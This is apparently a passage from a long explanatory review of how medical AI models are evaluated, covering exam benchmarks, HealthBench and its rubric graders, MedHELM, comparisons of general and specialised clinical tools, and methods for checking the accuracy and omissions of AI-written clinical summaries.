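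On the JAMA questions, removing the images lowered GPT-5's score by less than four points, so a high score on those questions is poor evidence that a model can read medical images. Its 37.7% without images on questions that clinicians had picked because they need the image is harder to explain, since guessing among five options would give 20%. Gu and colleagues suspect that GPT-5 relied on memorised questions and learned associations. The options may also give away information about the answer, because question writers choose wrong answers that resemble the right one. When the researchers replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones and withheld the image, GPT-5 dropped to 20%, which fits either explanation. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without the images because it usually refused to answer, which would have been the better behaviour in a clinic.

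Other results in the study are weaker evidence than its title suggests. After reordering, the score fell from 37.7% to 32.0%, a difference of ten questions out of 175 that could be due to chance. With the image present, GPT-5's score rose.

GPT-5's score fell to 51.7% when the images were swapped so that a different option became correct. Gu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models rely on learned pairings of images and answers and fail to revise their choices. But a model that ignored the new images and kept its old answers would have scored at most about 17%, so GPT-5 evidently did revise its answer in many cases. The researchers also concede that some of the new images may be harder to read.

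### Revealing the case in stages

In all these checks, the model still receives a complete case. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) presented 29 published cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work, to 21 models one piece at a time. Early in each case, the models had to give a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the patient's symptoms. Later questions covered tests, the final diagnosis and treatment. Each model worked through every case three times, and medical students marked the answers.

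Overall accuracy ranged from 81% to 90%. The models did best on the final diagnosis and worst on the differential, though how badly they did on the differential depends on the measure. In a commentary on the study, the physician Peter Attia puts accuracy on the differential at around 75%, while Rao and colleagues report that failure rates for the same answers often exceeded 80%. The press release from the hospital group Mass General Brigham, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, makes the slightly stronger claim that every model failed more than 80% of the time.

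Both figures can be right, because a question about the differential has several correct answers. Suppose that one such question, about the woman with the sudden headache, offers eight conditions, and the key marks five as plausible. A model ticks four of the five and adds one that doesn't belong. It has judged six of the eight conditions correctly, which is 75%. The failure rate gives no partial credit, so it counts the whole answer as a failure. Now suppose the model answers ten questions like this:

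| Conditions judged correctly | Number of questions | Partial credit | Fully correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 1 | 100% | Yes |
| 6 of 8 | 7 | 75% | No |
| 5 of 8 | 2 | 62.5% | No |

The average credit is 75%, and the failure rate is 90%.

Neither number shows which diagnoses the model missed. Omitting a bleed around the brain, which could kill the patient, counts the same as omitting a rare and harmless condition. The strict measure also exaggerates the difference between stages, because a differential usually has several right answers and a final diagnosis only one, so there are more ways to fall short of full marks on the differential. With partial credit, the gap in the study's regression is still about 21 points, so the model is weaker at differentials, but by less than the failure rates suggest.

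Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on a single answer too early. The marking can't confirm this, because it fails lists with an extra condition as well as lists with a missing one. The results also call for caution because the researchers left optional reasoning modes off, used public cases, and did not give clinicians the same test. Attia cites a study in the journal Science in which OpenAI's o1-preview matched or beat physicians, with its largest advantage in early triage, when the least information is available. This is close to the opposite of what we would expect if models failed at the start of a case.

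*Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* compares models with two physicians on a single exam in prenatal diagnosis. It reports that models equalled or beat the physicians on questions of factual recall, but on case vignettes even the best model trailed the more senior physician, a chief physician, by up to 25 points. Two physicians are a small comparison group, but the result suggests that a score combining both kinds of question can hide a weakness on case vignettes, which are closer to practice.

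Rao and colleagues also propose a new summary score, PrIME-LLM, which they say separates models better than accuracy does. They plot a model's accuracy in five areas on a radar chart and divide the area of the shape by the area that perfect accuracy would give. With five equally spaced axes, this equals the average product of neighbouring accuracies, so a model that gets 80% in every area scores 0.64 and one that gets 88% scores 0.77. The models in the study scored from 0.64 to 0.78. Most of the extra spread therefore comes from multiplying the accuracies together, and the new score ranks the models almost exactly as accuracy does (a correlation of 0.98). Someone choosing a model would learn more from the five separate accuracies.

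### Asking whether scores predict anything else

An artificial exam could still be useful if models that do well on it also do well at other medical work. Kim and Yoon (2025) tested this in *Questioning Our Questions* by comparing 702 evaluations of 85 models, taken from 168 published studies, with the same models' benchmark scores. MedQA scores predicted the evaluation results best, with a rank correlation of 0.59.

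A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree, from 1 (the same order) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (reversed). Kim and Yoon calculated it separately for each task, and the average task covered only 3.6 models. If three models rank A, B, C on MedQA and A, C, B on a clinical task, the correlation is 0.5. So 0.59 means, roughly, that models that do better on clinical tasks usually rank higher on MedQA, but models next to each other in the ranking are often swapped. The benchmarks' rankings agreed more closely with one another, with correlations averaging 0.79.

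The average hides large differences between kinds of work.

| Task | Correlation with MedQA | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 0.80 | 5 |
| Clinical knowledge | 0.70 | 25 |
| Diagnosis | 0.70 | 26 |
| Answering patients | 0.52 | 7 |
| Overall management | 0.48 | 14 |
| Extracting information from text | 0.28 | 13 |

Some rows have so few tasks that the order of the top three means little. The low figure for extracting information matters more, because pulling facts out of records is now among clinicians' most common uses of these models.

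Kim and Yoon describe the evaluations they compared with benchmark scores as "real-world clinical performance", which is an overstatement. Two-thirds of the evaluations were themselves multiple-choice tests, and about 78% drew on vignettes, quizzes or board exams. MedQA's correlation was 0.76 with evaluations based on board exams and 0.54 with those based on vignettes. The study therefore largely shows that scores on one exam predict scores on another, and it contains hardly any evidence about what happened to patients.

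Kim and Yoon's results also come from an earlier generation of models. Their literature search ended in January 2025, more than half of the evaluations were of GPT models, and no GPT model in the final ranking was newer than GPT-4o. They had to estimate 42% of the medical benchmark scores because nobody had published them. Scores ranged widely then, which made a ranking easy to predict, but today's top models score too close together on MedQA for their order to predict much.

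### Doctors' exam scores and their patients

The best evidence for exams comes from a study of doctors. In a 2024 JAMA paper, Gray and colleagues linked the certification exam scores of nearly 7,000 newly trained US hospital doctors to about 455,000 hospital stays by patients on Medicare, the public insurance that mainly covers people over 65. Patients whose doctors scored in the top quarter were about 8% less likely to die within seven days, and about 9% less likely to return to hospital in that time, than patients whose doctors scored in the bottom quarter. The ratings that supervisors gave the same doctors during training were not associated with either outcome.

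Norcini and colleagues had already found a similar relationship in 2014 among doctors in Pennsylvania who had trained abroad. A licensing exam score about 20 points higher was associated with a death rate about 4% lower among the doctors' hospital patients.

These comparisons are between doctors whose patients were not randomly assigned, so some of the link may come from where high scorers choose to work. Still, a multiple-choice exam predicted deaths and supervisors' direct observation did not, which is good evidence that exams test more than trivia.

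The link need not hold for a language model. All the doctors Gray and colleagues studied had treated patients under supervision for years before taking the exam. They had learned to take a history, examine a patient, and notice when someone looked worse than their test results. The exam measured differences in knowledge among people who already had these skills. Their scores probably also reflected habits that help patients directly, such as reading widely and checking details. A developer can raise a model's score by training it on exam questions without the model acquiring any of those habits.

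Doctors also act on their own knowledge. A doctor who remembers that methimazole is risky in early pregnancy prescribes something else. A model's advice has an effect only if someone follows it, and the Kenyan clinicians usually did not follow even the most serious alerts in full. The studies of doctors also don't cover scores as high as those of the strongest models, which are already well above the 87% that Nananukul and Kejriwal quote for human experts on MedQA. A difference between weak and strong doctors is weak evidence about what changes when a score rises from 95% to 97%.

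Medical knowledge surely matters in a model as it does in a doctor, and a tool that lacks it will mislead the people who rely on it. But to learn whether higher exam scores lead to healthier patients, researchers would have to run tools with different scores in similar clinics and compare patients' outcomes. The Kenyan trial compared one tool with none, so it didn't test this.

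## Grading free-text answers and tasks taken from real records

When a language model answers a patient's question in its own words, there is no answer key, and doctors often disagree about what a good reply looks like. Usually, clinicians write a rubric, and a second language model, called the model grader, checks the reply against it.

### From a rubric to a score

OpenAI released the best-known test of this kind, HealthBench, in May 2025. It has 5,000 conversations between a model and a member of the public or a health professional, and 262 physicians wrote the rubrics, according to the paper's abstract on LLM Stats' *HealthBench Consensus* page. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, almost ten per conversation. The conversations can have several turns, but the model under test replies only to the last message.

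Each criterion carries points, positive for something the reply should do and negative for something it should avoid. The score is the points earned divided by the sum of the positive points. Here is an invented rubric for the woman with the sudden headache:

| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells her to go to an emergency department now | +10 | Yes |
| Asks how quickly the pain reached its peak | +7 | No |
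| Explains the danger in plain words | +5 | Yes |
| Suggests aspirin, which could make a bleed worse | −8 | Yes |

The reply earns 10 + 5 − 8 = 7 points out of a possible 22, or 32%. A reply that asked about the onset and explained the danger but never sent her to hospital would earn 12 points, or 55%. Many doctors would prefer the first reply, despite the aspirin, because it gets her to a scanner. Anyone choosing a model should therefore look at how often it meets the critical criteria as well as its total score.

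Scoring by points also favours longer answers, because each extra sentence may meet a positive criterion, and padding loses points only if a negative criterion covers it. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), which describes a rival suite of tests, criticises HealthBench's rubrics for favouring exhaustive, risk-averse replies.

OpenAI now corrects HealthBench scores for reply length. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a reply of 2,000 characters keeps its score, each further 500 characters lowers it by 2.99 points, and shorter replies gain at the same rate. The choice of penalty determines which of two models ranks higher, since GPT-5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by 58.4 to 56.9 before the correction and trails it by 56.5 to 58.3 afterward.

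A "HealthBench" score can also refer to any of several versions of the benchmark. GPT-6 Astra scores 58.3 on the full set and 36.6 on HealthBench Hard, which contains 1,000 conversations that were difficult for earlier models. It scores 95.5 on HealthBench Consensus, which keeps only criteria that several physicians agreed on. GPT-5.6 Sol also scores 95.5 on Consensus, so that version hardly separates recent models. OpenAI believes the full set is also nearing a "noise ceiling", where further gains are weak evidence of better replies.

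### Checking the grader

Researchers check a model grader by comparing its verdicts with physicians' verdicts on some of the same replies. Simple agreement is a misleading measure because, if replies meet 80% of the criteria, a grader that always answers "met" will agree with the physicians 80% of the time. HealthBench instead used macro F1, which scores a grader separately on "met" and "not met" and averages the two scores. The always-"met" grader would get 0.89 on "met" and 0 on "not met", for an average of 0.44.

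Physicians also disagree with one another, which limits how well any grader can match them. In the MedHELM study, a jury of three language models rated replies for accuracy, completeness and clarity, and twenty clinicians rated 56 of the same replies. The researchers measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters score the replies consistently and near 0 when their ratings are unrelated. It was 0.47 between the jury and the clinicians, and 0.43 among the clinicians.

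The clinicians' agreement with one another was low, at 0.43, so the jury may only be matching an unreliable standard. BERTScore, an older program that measures how closely a text resembles a reference answer, reached 0.44 on the same replies. A sample of 56 replies is too small to distinguish that from the jury's 0.47, so this check is weak evidence that the jury judges medicine any better than a comparison of wording does.

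A grader can agree with physicians on every criterion and still miss something important, because it checks only the listed criteria. A reply that gives a dangerous dose loses no points for it if no criterion mentions doses. Verdicts are also yes or no, so "Go to an emergency department now" earns the same ten points whether it opens the reply or follows a long list of harmless possibilities, where a frightened person may never reach it. A grader that has learned the same outdated advice as the model under test will probably accept it.

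### HealthBench Professional

In April 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, a version of HealthBench that covers clinicians' own use of chatbots for consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research. OpenAI chose the 525 tasks from 15,079. About a third come from red teaming, in which doctors deliberately looked for the models' weaknesses, and OpenAI included the conversations that were hardest for its own models 3.5 times as often as they occurred, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*.

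Doctors who wrote their own replies, with unlimited time and web access, scored 43.7. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a product that adds medical search and other tools. The product raised the same model's score by 10.9 points, more than the 4.4-point gap between GPT-5.4 on its own and the doctors.

A score of 59.0 is the average share of rubric points earned, not the share of patients the product handles well. The score is also lower because the test overrepresents hard questions. Suppose 10% of clinicians' questions are hard, and a model earns 80% of the points on ordinary questions and 30% on hard ones. It would average 75% in everyday use. If hard questions were 3.5 times as common in the test, they would make up 35% of it, and the same model would average 62.5%.

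The 59.0 is a poor guide to performance in ordinary use. OpenAI reports that before the launch of ChatGPT for Clinicians, doctors tried it in 6,924 conversations from their daily work and rated 99.6% of the replies safe and accurate, or all but about 28. The 99.6% isn't the true success rate either, because the doctors were OpenAI's testers and "safe and accurate" is a much lower bar than meeting every item on a specialist's list.

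The doctors' score of 43.7 is low partly because other doctors wrote the rubrics, and a busy expert doesn't write down everything another expert would list. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) gives better evidence that the company's models write good replies. A panel of physicians compared 3,500 replies from models and other physicians. They rated GPT-5.5 Instant higher than the physicians on every quality they judged, including accuracy and completeness, and found that it missed warning signs less often. But OpenAI ran the comparison, and physicians had already reviewed more than 700,000 example replies to shape how its models answer, so the panel may have been rewarding a style tuned to physicians' taste.

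The selection also affects comparisons between developers, probably to OpenAI's disadvantage. Suppose two equally good models each fail one question in five, independently of each other. On a test made only of questions the first model failed, the first would score 0% and the second 80%. OpenAI's selection was much milder, but it has an effect in the same direction. However, OpenAI organised the rubrics and trains its models with feedback from physicians it works with, so the rubrics may suit the way its models answer. Nobody outside the company can measure the net result of these two effects.

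The most recent scores come from several places, and the methods differ.

| Who answered | Score | Who scored it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 43.7 | OpenAI, April 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 | OpenAI, April 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.6 | OpenAI's launch table for Astra, adjusted for length |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 | OpenAI, adjusted for length |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.9 | OpenAI's launch table for Astra, adjusted for length |
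| GPT-6 Astra | 64.7 | OpenAI, adjusted for length, corrected in September |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66.0 | Anthropic, length adjustment not stated |

The two Claude Fable scores are from a blog post by Vellum, a software company. The post also lists Astra's launch score as 63.4, which OpenAI later raised to 64.7 after finding a misconfiguration in its test. The 1.3-point difference is almost a third of Astra's lead over Sol.

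A Hacker News reader took the figure in the last row from Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and noted that the two models share the same weights. OpenAI gave Fable 5 a score of 60.9, while Anthropic gave what is essentially the same model 66.0. Reply length could explain the whole gap. HealthBench Professional deducts 1.47 points per 500 characters, so an average reply of about 3,700 characters would lower 66.0 to 60.9. For comparison, GPT-5.5's replies averaged 3,818 characters. Fable also routes some high-risk biology questions to an older model, which may lower its score slightly. LLM Reference's *HealthBench Professional*, a page that collects scores, treats only the length-adjusted scores as comparable.

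Astra therefore leads on OpenAI's method, but a table that mixed the two companies' numbers would put Claude first. The drop from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is hard to interpret because an adjusted score falls if a model's medical answers get worse or get longer. For its own models, OpenAI publishes the unadjusted score and average answer length alongside the adjusted score, and all three are worth asking for.

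### General chatbots and specialised medical tools

Hospitals and doctors can also choose products made for medicine, such as OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. Both search medical literature and base their answers on what they find, which their makers present as an advantage over a general chatbot. The most thorough independent comparison is *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath et al., 2026), which Nature Medicine published with its peer reviews.

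The first of the comparison's three stages used 500 MedQA questions. The general models in the first version scored between 91.4% and 96.2%, and the two tools scored 89.6% and 88.4%. The second stage used 500 HealthBench prompts, with GPT-4.1 as the only grader.

| System (first version) | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.7% |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 75.2% |
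| OpenEvidence | 74.3% |

These are consensus scores, which is why they look so much higher than OpenAI's 58.3 for a newer model.

One reviewer argued that OpenAI had made the test, the grader and the winning model, so GPT-5 might have won by writing in the style OpenAI's graders reward. The reviewer also pointed out that the researchers had typed questions into the medical tools' websites but reached the general models through a programming interface, with different hidden instructions and length limits. Both benchmarks were public, so the models might have trained on them. The other reviewer added that developers update general models more often than medical ones, which favours the general models on any older test, and that tools written for doctors shouldn't lose marks for being hard for patients to follow.

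Vishwanath and colleagues addressed most of this with new data. They drew 100 questions, stripped of identifying details, that clinicians at the NYU Langone hospitals had asked the hospitals' secure GPT chatbot. The questions had never been public. Six systems answered them: newer versions of the three general models, the two medical tools and Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results. Twelve US clinicians graded the replies without knowing which system had written them, with three rating each reply from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity.

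| System | Average mark (1 to 4) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 |

All twelve clinicians ranked the general models above the medical tools. The gap of about 0.3 between Claude and OpenEvidence is equivalent to OpenEvidence scoring one mark lower on three replies in ten. OpenEvidence lost most on clarity, where it averaged 2.84. The clinicians flagged harmful content and invented facts about equally often for all six systems, though with 100 questions the study could easily miss a difference in rare, serious errors.

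The clinicians agreed much better about systems than about single replies. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.10 to 0.20 for individual replies. Between 89% and 95% of ratings were within one mark of each other, but that is likely on a four-point scale when most marks are high. Each system's average combines 300 sets of ratings, so the disagreements largely cancel out, and a hospital has more reason to trust the ranking of systems than one clinician's rating of a single answer.

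UpToDate refused to answer 19% of the questions, compared with 1% to 3% for the general models and OpenEvidence, so its ranking could depend on how refusals were scored. In the extreme case where every refusal received the lowest mark, the answers it did give would have averaged 3.68, level with Gemini's. It would then be a cautious tool with good answers rather than a poor one. Whether that caution is an advantage depends on whether it could have answered the refused questions safely.

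For the HealthBench stage, the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 with a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. That weakens the objection about OpenAI, but these three were also the general models under test, so each helped grade its own answers. The reviewer accepted the new panel as an improvement, said the physicians' ratings should come first as evidence, and added, "We are being played by the tech companies." The researchers also dropped their grouped comparison of three general models with two tools, which had too few systems to support a claim about either kind.

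They couldn't fix the difference in access because the tools have no programming interface. They also switched on web search for the general models. This is realistic, but the MedQA questions are online, so search may have helped at that stage. In the second round of review, reviewers asked for costs, response times and the quality of citations. Citation quality matters a lot to a doctor who wants to check an answer.

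The new questions are also biased, because clinicians had typed them into a GPT chatbot and so already thought them suitable for one. The same people might ask OpenEvidence something else, such as which trials support a treatment. One reviewer also cited NOHARM, a benchmark of clinical safety on which a specialised model narrowly beat the best general one. The result is solid for these two tools on these questions, but it doesn't settle whether specialisation helps in general.

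The tools have since changed. Bruce (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that OpenEvidence had announced three new models for US clinicians in September 2026, and another model, Darwin, with the first perfect score on MedQA. Some of MedQA's answer keys are probably wrong, so a perfect score should make a reader more suspicious unless the company corrected the keys first. OpenEvidence had also announced a perfect score on US licensing questions in 2025, but Vishwanath and colleagues later measured 89.6%.

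### Tasks taken from hospital records

Besides holding conversations, clinical staff write notes, assign billing codes, search records and arrange appointments. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* started from a list of such work. Twenty-nine clinicians from 14 specialties reviewed a draft, and the final version has 121 tasks in 22 groups and five broad categories. The researchers then found or built 37 benchmarks so that every group had at least one. Twelve of the 13 new ones use electronic health records. The researchers keep 14 of the datasets private, partly so that no developer can train on them.

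DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini tied for the highest win rate, 66%, among the nine models tested. All nine date from 2024 or early 2025, so the ranking is out of date.

| Category | Benchmarks | Scores of most models (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Patient communication and education | 8 | 0.76–0.89 |
| Writing clinical notes | 6 | 0.74–0.85 |
| Clinical decision support | 12 | 0.63–0.77 |
| Help with medical research | 6 | 0.65–0.75 |
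| Administration and workflow | 5 | 0.53–0.63 |

The models did worst on tasks with one exact answer: calculating a medical value from a patient's notes, turning a research question into a database query, and assigning billing codes. They did best at extracting specific information from notes. The researchers attribute the pattern to the models' strength in natural language and weakness in structured reasoning.

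The grading method may also contribute to the gap in scores. A jury of language models rates written notes and can give a mediocre one partial credit, while a billing code is either right or wrong. Scores of 0.85 for notes and 0.60 for administration therefore don't show that a model is safer writing notes, since mistakes in notes could be harder to see. Human scores would help, but the researchers warn that the published ones come from different protocols and aren't directly comparable.

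MedHELM's rankings also differ from general ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked at the 86th percentile on general tests and the 44th on the medical suite. But with nine models, each place is worth about 11 percentile points, so the difference is a few places.

BRIDGE, a benchmark of tasks built from real clinical text, shows a starker contrast, with scores of about 92 on exam questions and 44.8 on its own tasks. The gap is good evidence that an exam score doesn't carry over to work with records, but weak evidence that models do such work half as well as they answer exam questions, because the two scores have different scales. Random guessing earns 25% on a four-option exam and almost nothing when the task is to pick one code out of thousands. In extraction tasks, a model may also lose marks for answering "chest pain" where the key has "severe chest pain". A score of 44.8 could be bad or close to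 what a careful person would get, and finding out would require people to do the same tasks under the same rules.

### Whether the tests match what doctors ask

An American Medical Association survey found that 72% of US doctors used AI in clinical practice in 2026, up from 48% the year before, The Decoder reported. Knowledge of how people use these tools has grown more slowly. Test makers could decide how much weight to give diagnosis, drug questions, letters and paperwork if they knew how doctors divide their use among them.

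MedHELM's list describes what people in healthcare do, so it doesn't show how often they ask a model to do each task. The clinicians rated its coverage 4.21 out of 5, so it probably omits little, but the suite's average gives each of its 37 benchmarks the same weight. Suppose a model scores 0.85 on notes and 0.60 on administration. A clinic that uses it for notes 80% of the time and administration the rest would see an average of 0.80, and one with the opposite mix would see 0.65. Fifteen of the 22 groups also depend on a single benchmark, so one odd dataset can decide a group's result.

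HealthBench reflects how patients use chatbots better than how doctors do. OpenAI says more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week, and their questions about lab results, appointments and insurance resemble many of the benchmark's conversations. Doctors usually want a short answer and then ask a follow-up, which a test of one reply can't capture. HealthBench Professional comes closer to doctors' use because its three areas are tasks clinicians do with a chatbot, but it selects hard cases, so its mix of tasks is deliberately different from that of a working day.

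The 100 questions from NYU Langone are the closest thing here to a sample of what doctors ask, but they come from one hospital group and one chatbot. A hospital could cheaply improve on this by drawing a few hundred questions at random from its own system's logs, removing identifying details and having its clinicians grade the replies blind. It should keep the easy questions because they make up most of the work, and without them the score would have the same problem as the 59.0.

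Even with a perfect sample of questions, none of these tests would show what happens after a clinician reads an answer, because nobody acts on the graded text. The graders of the NYU Langone questions saw six replies to each, long after the clinician who asked had made a decision about the patient. When UpToDate refuses a question, the graders have little to mark, but a clinician on a ward has to look elsewhere, perhaps with less time left.

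## Judging summaries of records and visits

Mistakes in a summary of a patient's record are harder to catch than mistakes in a chatbot's answer to a medical question. A doctor who doubts the answer can look it up, but people read a summary to avoid reading the record. If the summary leaves out an allergy, they can't tell from the rest of the text. Anyone judging a summary therefore has to compare it with its source and check for omissions as well as errors.

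### Who reads the summary

The word "summary" covers several different jobs.

| Task | Source | Usual reader | Decision it feeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising a long record | Years of notes, letters and test results | A clinician about to see the patient | What to ask, test and prescribe |
| Writing a discharge summary | Notes from one hospital stay | The patient's family doctor | Which drugs to continue, which results to chase |
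| Drafting a note from a recorded visit | The conversation | The clinician who held it, then colleagues and billing staff | Later treatment, and the bill |
| Rewriting a report for the patient | One finished document | The patient | Whether to follow the plan, when to seek help |

Good results on one summarization task are weak evidence about the others, because the tasks differ in how easily readers can catch errors and how much the summary must leave out. A clinician who reads a draft note minutes after the visit can still remember the conversation. A family doctor reading a discharge summary wasn't at the hospital, and a patient may not know enough to suspect an error. A one-page report can keep all its content in plain language, but a summary of ten years of notes has to drop almost everything, so its quality depends on what it drops.

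Suppose the woman with the sudden headache did reach a scanner. Surgeons sealed the burst aneurysm, but the scan also showed a smaller one that hadn't burst and needs to be checked again in six months. Her family doctor will learn this only from the discharge summary.

### Similarity to a reference text

The automatic measures that need the least computation compare the model's text with a clinician's. ROUGE counts the words or phrases they share. Suppose the clinician wrote "CT shows no evidence of subarachnoid haemorrhage" and the model wrote "CT shows evidence of subarachnoid haemorrhage". All six of the model's words are in the reference (a precision of 100%), and six of the reference's seven words are in the model's sentence (a recall of 86%). ROUGE combines these into a score of 0.92 out of 1. "Scan negative for bleeding around the brain" would be correct but score 0, because it shares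 no words with the reference.

Embedding similarity avoids that unfair zero. BERTScore, the program that did about as well as a jury of models in the MedHELM study, turns each word into a list of numbers that reflects its context. It then pairs each word with its closest match in the other text and averages the similarities. "Bleeding" matches "haemorrhage" well, but because words used in similar contexts get similar numbers, "left" can also match "right" closely, and "5 mg" can match "50 mg". Averaging further reduces the effect of an error on the score. If a wrong dose lowers one word's similarity from 1 to 0.6 in a 200-word summary, the average falls by 0.002.

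Faults in the reference also distort both measures. If the clinician left out a second aneurysm, a model that mentions it scores lower for the extra words. In *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026) object that many studies still rely on such scores, which don't show whether a report missed a critical lesion or saved the physician any work.

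### Checking one claim at a time

A more informative method is to split the summary into single claims and check each one against the source. Suppose the woman's discharge summary contains 40 claims and the record supports 38 of them, or 95%. The other two are fabrications. The summary gives the wrong day for the operation and describes her as a non-smoker when she smokes a pack a day.

This check can't find anything missing, and a summary consisting of one true sentence would score 100%. So clinicians also list the facts that the summary ought to contain, preferably before they see it. If they list 50 and the summary has 41, it has kept 82%. (One claim can carry two facts, such as a drug and the reason for it, which is how 38 supported claims can cover 41 facts.)

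Eight of the nine missing facts might be normal blood test results, and the ninth might be the second aneurysm. The summary would still score 82% if it had kept the aneurysm and dropped one more blood test result, so checkers need to grade each error by how much it could harm the patient. The score also depends on who wrote the list of facts. A stricter panel might name only 20 essential facts, and a summary that kept 19 of them would score 95%.

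The record can support a claim in a summary even though the claim is false. If an old note lists a drug that the patient has since stopped taking, a summary that repeats the old note passes a check against the record.

Low error rates per sentence add up over a whole note. If 1.5% of sentences contain a fabrication, and the errors are independent, 26% of 20-sentence notes contain at least one (1 − 0.985²⁰). Real errors probably cluster, because a model that gets a drug's name wrong may repeat the mistake throughout the note. With the same average of 0.3 fabrications per note, only 10% of notes would be affected if each of those had three.

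Some tasks produce a list, such as a patient's current drugs, and one number can then cover both wrong additions and missed items. McKinney and colleagues recommend the Tversky index when one kind of error is worse than the other. It divides the number of correct items by the sum of that number, the wrong additions multiplied by one weight, and the missed items multiplied by another. Suppose a patient takes ten drugs. One summary lists eight of them and nothing else, and another lists all ten plus two that the patient doesn't take. The first scores higher only if the weight on wrong additions is more than 1.25 times the weight on missed items.

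| Weight on additions | Weight on omissions | Eight correct, two missed | Ten correct, two added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.85 |

The ranking depends on the weights, so clinicians should choose them for the decision at hand, and researchers should fix them before seeing any results. When a pharmacist checks for interactions, a drug missing from the summary is probably worse than an extra one.

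### Rating scales and model graders

Checking claims is slow, so many studies ask clinicians to rate whole documents. The PDSQI-9, which has nine items, is a common instrument for rating summaries. *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology* describes a pilot in which breast surgeons and physician assistants used a modified version to rate summaries of records that had arrived from other hospitals as scanned files.

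Ratings are a better way to find bad writing than missing facts. In *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation*, 30 physicians and psychologists gave notes drafted from their consultations an average rating of 4.3 out of 5. Comprehensibility scored highest (4.6) and thoroughness lowest (3.9). Hagland (2026) reports a similar split in *Pediatric nurses put AI-generated surgical handoffs to the test*. Nurses who reviewed 117 summaries of children's operations found that the AI could make surgeons' notes clearer, but its accuracy and timeliness remained in question. Raters can judge clarity from the summary alone, but to judge accuracy they also have to read the source.

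A model grader can read the whole source every time, but researchers first need to check its verdicts against clinicians' verdicts, as with rubrics. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used such graders. Agreement with experts was often moderate to strong but varied a lot between tasks. Graders may favour longer texts, fluent but weak reasoning, and the output of related models. The preference for length matters here because a longer summary keeps more facts but defeats its purpose if it grows too long. Graders can probably find fabrications more easily than omissions, because checking for a fabrication only requires looking for support for one claim, while finding an omission requires deciding which facts in the record matter to this patient.

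### How often summaries go wrong

In a 2024 Nature Medicine study, Van Veen and colleagues adapted eight language models to four summarization tasks, including condensing radiology reports and patients' questions. Ten physicians compared the best model's summaries with those written by medical experts. They rated the model's summary as equivalent in 45% of cases, better in 36% and worse in 19%. They also estimated that relying on the experts' summaries would be slightly more likely to cause harm (14%, against 12% for the model's). Word-overlap and embedding scores correlated only weakly with the physicians' judgements.

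The models are now old, and newer ones surely write better. The texts were also short, so the result is weak evidence of how well a model can summarize a record of several hundred pages, where it can miss far more.

In 2025, Asgari and colleagues published in npj Digital Medicine a count of errors in notes written by a language model. Most of the team worked at Tortus AI, which makes software for drafting notes. Clinicians checked each sentence of 450 notes that the model had written from consultation transcripts. They graded an error as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the diagnosis or treatment.

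| | Fabrications | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences affected | 191 of 12,999 in the notes | 1,712 of 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Rate | 1.47% | 3.45% |
| Share graded major | 44% | 17% |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

The two rates look similar only because they have different denominators. Each note had about 29 sentences and each transcript about 110, so there were nine omissions for every fabrication. A fabrication was more likely to be serious, but major omissions still outnumbered major fabrications by more than three to one. A vendor that quotes only its fabrication rate leaves out the larger problem. The counts cover 18 combinations of prompts and workflows, some of them deliberately crude, and the best did much better than average.

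Hospital doctors make such errors too. In a 2025 study in JAMA Internal Medicine, Williams and colleagues had physicians review two discharge summaries for each of 100 hospital stays, one written by a doctor and one by a language model. The reviewers rated the two sets about equal in overall quality, but the model's summaries averaged 2.91 errors each and the doctors' 1.82. The overall ratings did not reflect this difference of about one error per summary.

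Recent press reports stress readability. Spangler (2026), in *Study: AI could make docs' work easier and better*, describes work at Stony Brook University in which AI was better than doctors at writing simple, concise plans for care after a hospital stay. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Künstliche Intelligenz erstellt teilweise bessere Entlassungsberichte* (2026) calls AI discharge reports better "in part". Shorter text is an improvement only if the omitted details were safe to leave out, so these claims need to be reported with a count of omissions.

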